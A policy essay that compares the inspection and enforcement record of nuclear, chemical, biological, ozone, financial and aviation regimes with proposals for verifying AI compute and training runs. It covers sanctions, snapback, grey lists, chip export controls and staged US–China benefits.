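Nuclear inspection is a good model for counting AI hardware. Scholefield and colleagues cite the argument that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and so is enriched uranium. The model works much less well for checking how people use the hardware. Dust in a building can show that someone enriched uranium there years earlier, but a data centre gives off similar heat whether it is training a frontier model or rendering a film. Once the job ends, the main evidence is in logs that the owner can delete in minutes. A challenge inspection that allowed 108 hours before entry would be almost useless unless the machines had already stored their logs where the owner could not alter them.

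Counting also fails for trained models, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original unchanged. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock that inspectors measure, by about eight kilograms if the thief takes what the IAEA assumes a bomb requires. Counting has a similar problem in biology, because a bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours if it has enough nutrients. An inspector who confirms that a freezer holds only a small sample therefore learns little about how much the laboratory could have next week.

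The ozone case is even harder to copy. CFC-11 has no significant natural source, so an unexplained rise means that people released it. But dangerous microbes also occur in nature, which is why the Soviet story about meat was believable. Revill (2024) points out in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that negotiators may now have methods of tracing microbes that they lacked in the 1990s. Investigators can compare the genes of an outbreak strain with laboratory samples, but only if the laboratories supply them. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident.

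Laboratory equipment, door locks and stock systems now keep digital records, which give inspectors another kind of evidence. Drug manufacturers and other industries already use AI to find anomalies in their records, and inspectors could do the same in laboratories. For example, they could ask why someone opened a freezer every night at a vaccine plant with no night shift. But *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the use of AI to find weapons programmes or verify the ban as "largely untested". It also discusses shared digital ledgers that reveal any later change to a record. Such a ledger cannot show that the original entry was true, and a secret laboratory would keep its real records elsewhere.

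The delays in detection are the most worrying part of the comparison. The ozone layer could withstand five years of illegal emissions with limited damage, but an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks. In AI, a nine-year delay would be more than twice as long as the period from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to the end of 2026, and a training run at California's threshold can finish in about three months. Regulators in both fields therefore need warning signs that appear before the dangerous work is complete.

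Suppliers' records are the most promising of these, and the Additional Protocol already uses them. States report their exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm what it received. The same comparison would work for AI chips. If Taiwan reported sending 50,000 chips to a country that had declared only 40,000, inspectors would know to look for the undeclared 10,000 before anyone had finished training a model on them.

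## How earlier regimes responded to violations

After inspectors discover that a country has hidden 10,000 chips, someone still has to enforce the rules. Governments that caught violators of earlier agreements asked the UN Security Council to act, shut the offender out of a market, or combined trade limits with money for countries willing to comply.

### North Korea and the Security Council

The Security Council can order every UN member to impose sanctions. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The IAEA has no such power, so when its board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the state to the Council.

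The UN Security Council acted too late on North Korea. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the country's plutonium did not match its declaration. The IAEA's board reported the discrepancy to the Council the following year, and a deal with the United States froze North Korea's main reactor from 1994. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members withdraw on three months' notice. The board referred the case again, but China opposed pressure and the Council did nothing. It imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

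Those sanctions became severe only after more tests. By the end of 2017 the Council had banned North Korean exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped the country's oil imports. Recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent the next year, but the weapons programme continued. North Korea's leaders had already paid for the weapons and saw them as protection against invasion, so they had little reason to give them up to regain export revenue.

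In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean missiles in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, now do this work through the MSMT. Before publishing *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the group contacted 35 countries and offered to publicise any steps they took to investigate or to send workers home. But the group relies partly on its members' intelligence, and a government that distrusts those members can dismiss its findings more easily than a UN report.

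North Korea's nuclear programme is still growing. The IAEA has identified another enrichment plant at the Yongbyon complex, according to CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026), and Euronews' *North Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the country is also enlarging its original one. In October a North Korean spokesperson said that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

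### Iran and sanctions without a veto

The Council acted much faster against Iran. The IAEA's board, with Russian and Chinese support, reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions that December. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks had probably done more economic damage than the UN measures, so the Council deserves only part of the credit for the deal.

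The deal's negotiators expected that a permanent member of the Security Council might one day protect Iran, so they reversed the effect of the veto. Under the *snapback* procedure, any of the deal's main participants could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A single veto could defeat that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained in August 2025. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* reports that the Council passed no resolution to keep the sanctions suspended, and they returned on 27 September.

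Russia and China call the procedure invalid and have obstructed the bodies that supervise the sanctions. The Council's sanctions committee had still not met a year after it was restored, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The two countries rejected eight candidates for an expert panel and then vetoed the panel's renewal on 17 September 2026 (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Britain says the sanctions still bind every country, but a government that sides with Russia can trade with Iran knowing that no UN expert will report it. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would therefore also need automatic funding and staff for whoever monitors them.

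The IAEA took almost 15 months to refer Iran to the UN Security Council after finding it in breach. Its board made that finding on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The board then postponed its report to the Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and sent it only on 9 September 2026, after a vote of 23 to 3 in which Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely.

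The attacks also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear activities. Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and it no longer knows where all of this uranium is. Iran had just declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it, but the bombing prevented the visit (Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). Remote monitoring has found no sign that Iran is repairing the damaged sites. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to those sites until the war ends for good and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

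Iran says that safe access is impossible. American diplomats reply that inspectors have kept working in Ukraine throughout a worse war. Whoever is right, a coalition considering bombing an illegal data centre should expect a similar problem, because the strike might destroy the building but leave nobody able to say where the surviving chips and model copies had gone.

### Syria's chemical attacks

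In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The UN Security Council, including Russia, warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke its commitments.

Syrian forces were soon dropping chlorine on rebel areas. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a team to identify who was responsible, and by late 2016 the team had blamed the government for three attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. That April a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. When the team blamed the government for that attack too, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

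Members of the convention then bypassed the Council. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, identify attackers itself. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three more attacks, and in April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The suspension required a two-thirds majority and nobody could veto it, but it did Syria almost no harm. President Bashar al-Assad's government never gave a full account of its weapons. After rebels overthrew it in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to search for what was left, possibly at more than 100 sites.

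The United States, joined in 2018 by Britain and France, also bombed Syrian military sites. Chemical attacks became rarer afterwards, but by then the government had retaken most of the areas it was fighting for, so it is hard to say how much the bombing contributed.

Better inspection would not have solved the problem in Syria. Each stronger finding made the investigators a greater threat to Syria's protector, which eventually shut them down. The response to North Korea in 2003 was also a failure of will, since North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors. Iran is a mixed case. The uranium traces were good evidence, but politics delayed the response. Since the attacks, even a united Council would not know how much uranium Iran still has or where all of it is.

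These are the exceptions. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors could draw conclusions about 179 states for 2025. Most of those states never come before the Council. But permanent members' interests can change, and the votes on Iran suggest that they no longer reliably agree even on nuclear matters, where Trager and colleagues thought their interests were closer than in AI.

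### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can damage a country's economy without Security Council approval. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards, and experts from other countries check whether each government has passed the required laws and whether those laws work. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on a "grey list" and agree a plan of reforms with it. The few countries on the blacklist face stronger measures. For Iran and North Korea, these include a call for other governments to restrict financial dealings with them.

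The grey list carries no formal penalty. Banks do most of the enforcing by asking more questions about payments to and from a listed country or by refusing to handle them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

By 2025 the FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries, and over 80 of them had completed their reforms and left the list. Pakistan, for example, completed 34 required actions between 2018 and 2022. Countries might have made some of these reforms anyway, but the political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. It is harder to show that the reforms reduced crime.

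Poorer countries have suffered much of the harm. A bank that earns little from a small African or Caribbean country may close its accounts there instead of checking each customer, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. In 2024 the FATF decided to focus on richer countries and give the least developed ones more time. Powerful states still receive gentler treatment. The FATF gave the United States its lowest rating in 2016 for failing to identify the real owners of companies, but never listed it. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not granted Ukraine's requests to blacklist it, because members decide by consensus and several large ones objected.

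### Aviation ratings

In aviation, different bodies handle inspection and punishment. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes serious concerns, but it cannot ground a plane. Each country decides which foreign airlines to admit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards. If a country drops to Category 2, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on the foreign airlines' flights. Existing flights can usually continue under closer supervision. A well-run airline therefore suffers when its government inspects badly, which gives it a reason to lobby for better inspectors.

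India lost its top rating in January 2014, approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors, and recovered the rating in April 2015. Mexico took a little over two years to recover its rating. Thailand, downgraded in 2015, took more than nine, although it replaced its regulator early on. All three countries had airlines that flew to the United States or wanted to. The rating puts far less pressure on a country whose airlines fly only within its own region.

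Some governments also lack the money or expertise to comply. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. The International Civil Aviation Organization later declared the problem solved. Trager and colleagues cite this case as a model for helping governments that cannot yet regulate AI.

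A 2022 review found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This supports market penalties, but governments may accept them mainly in treaties they already intended to obey.

### The ozone treaty's trade limits and fund

The Montreal Protocol kept the cost of joining low and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stopped selling CFCs to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was following the rules was exempt from these restrictions.

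Negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way. A ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would be difficult to enforce for the same reason.

India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer and should help pay for the solution. In 1990 members created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and gave developing countries about ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in funding, and every UN member has joined the treaty.

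When a member of the Montreal Protocol falls behind, a committee of ten states works out a plan with it. Members can suspend an offender's trading rights, but they prefer to offer help first. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members asked it to limit its exports mostly to former Soviet countries and made international funding depend on its progress. Donors later contributed about $19 million to close the factories, which stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late. A purely punitive response might have driven Russia out of the treaty.

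Governments gave up little by complying with the Montreal Protocol because chemical companies had found affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs. AI and biotechnology regulators will often lack this advantage. For example, a country asked to stop developing the most powerful AI may see no substitute for it.

### When sanctions change behaviour

These cases suggest that sanctions work best when the offender values what it would lose, few suppliers could replace it, the offender cannot block the decision, and reform brings the penalty to an end. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose an offender gains *R* each year by continuing its violation and loses *L* each year to sanctions. Let *r* be the chance, in its view, that sanctions would end if it reformed. Continuing is worth *R* − *L*, while reforming is worth −(1 − *r*)*L*. Reform is better when

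*r* × *L* > *R*.

If sanctions cost the offender $10 billion a year (*L*) and the violation is worth $4 billion, the offender should reform when it thinks the chance of relief is above 40 percent. If other suppliers replace 70 percent of the lost trade, *L* falls to $3 billion, and even certain relief would not make reform worthwhile. If the offender can veto the sanctions, *L* is zero.

A government on the grey list has seen dozens of others leave it, so it can expect a high *r*. Iran has reason to expect a low *r*, because President Trump left the 2015 deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping within the deal's nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year. For North Korea the difficulty is *R*, because no realistic loss of trade outweighs what its leaders believe is their survival.

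This approach also assumes that the offender can still undo the violation, which is possible with an enrichment plant but not with a released virus or a published AI model.

### Chips, cloud services and synthetic DNA

The products that AI developers and biologists depend on meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Product | Would an offender miss it? | Could suppliers refuse together? | How soon would refusal matter? |
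|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Yes, unless it can make its own | Fairly easily, because one to three companies dominate many stages of production | After months or years, because chips already delivered still work |
| Cloud computing | Yes, if it rents most of its computing power | With difficulty, because many countries have providers | Within minutes |
| Synthetic DNA | An honest laboratory would, but an attacker may need only one order | With great difficulty, because there are more than 700 known suppliers | Within days, but the customer can copy DNA it already has |

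Chips are the closest match to the nuclear and aviation cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would not need the Security Council, because supplier countries could each refuse to export. But they would have to stop one supplier from taking business that another had refused. Trager and colleagues point to a "no undercut" rule that some export control groups use for this purpose. If Japan refused to sell a chipmaking machine on safety grounds, for example, the Netherlands would consult it before selling a similar one.

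Suspending cloud access is a better response to small violations than stopping chip deliveries. A provider can suspend a customer during an investigation and restore service the same day if the customer is innocent, whereas a country that has lost chip deliveries may wait months for new ones. Suspension can still do serious harm if a hospital uses the same account, so regulators would need a fast appeals process.

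For DNA, governments would do better to exclude careless suppliers than to sanction whole countries. A ban on selling DNA to a country would mainly hurt its hospitals and universities. But if the United States and the EU both banned purchases from uncertified suppliers, a foreign company would lose a large share of its potential customers until it started screening. This would work only on companies that want to sell abroad, as in aviation.

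### When the offender has a veto

The hardest case is a violation by a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are both permanent members. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes, but not from votes on sanctions. If inspectors proved that either country had hidden an illegal training run, that country could veto the Council's response.

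Other bodies can act, but with limited results. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of leased foreign planes and re-registered them at home. The FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating and ICAO's members did not re-elect it to the organization's governing council, but Russia kept flying the planes. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and banned chip exports to it. Russia paid more for chips and bought many through third countries, and the war continued.

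China would be harder to isolate than Russia because its customers also depend on it. In October 2025, China tightened controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Within weeks, the United States agreed to a truce in which both sides suspended some export restrictions. The United States would be even harder to isolate because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands also rely on American technology or military protection, so they are unlikely to cut off their main ally over a training run.

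Permanent members have nevertheless corrected some violations. Without facing sanctions, Russia closed its CFC factories, and China acted against illegal CFC-11 after scientists traced the emissions. Compliance cost little in both cases. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites found in 1983, is a closer parallel to AI. Its location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States protested for six years and said it would not sign a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Soviet leaders wanted that treaty, and in 1989 they admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down.

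Withdrawing from a treaty over a violation has worked less well. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that a 1987 treaty prohibited. Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty no longer limited either country.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could use the Krasnoyarsk approach by delivering its benefits in stages. Each year of successful inspections might bring the next shipment of chips or exchange of safety research, and either side could withhold its part if the other refused an inspection. A country that cheated would risk losing these benefits without a vote in the Council. The approach would fail if one country came to value winning the AI race more than everything the other could offer.
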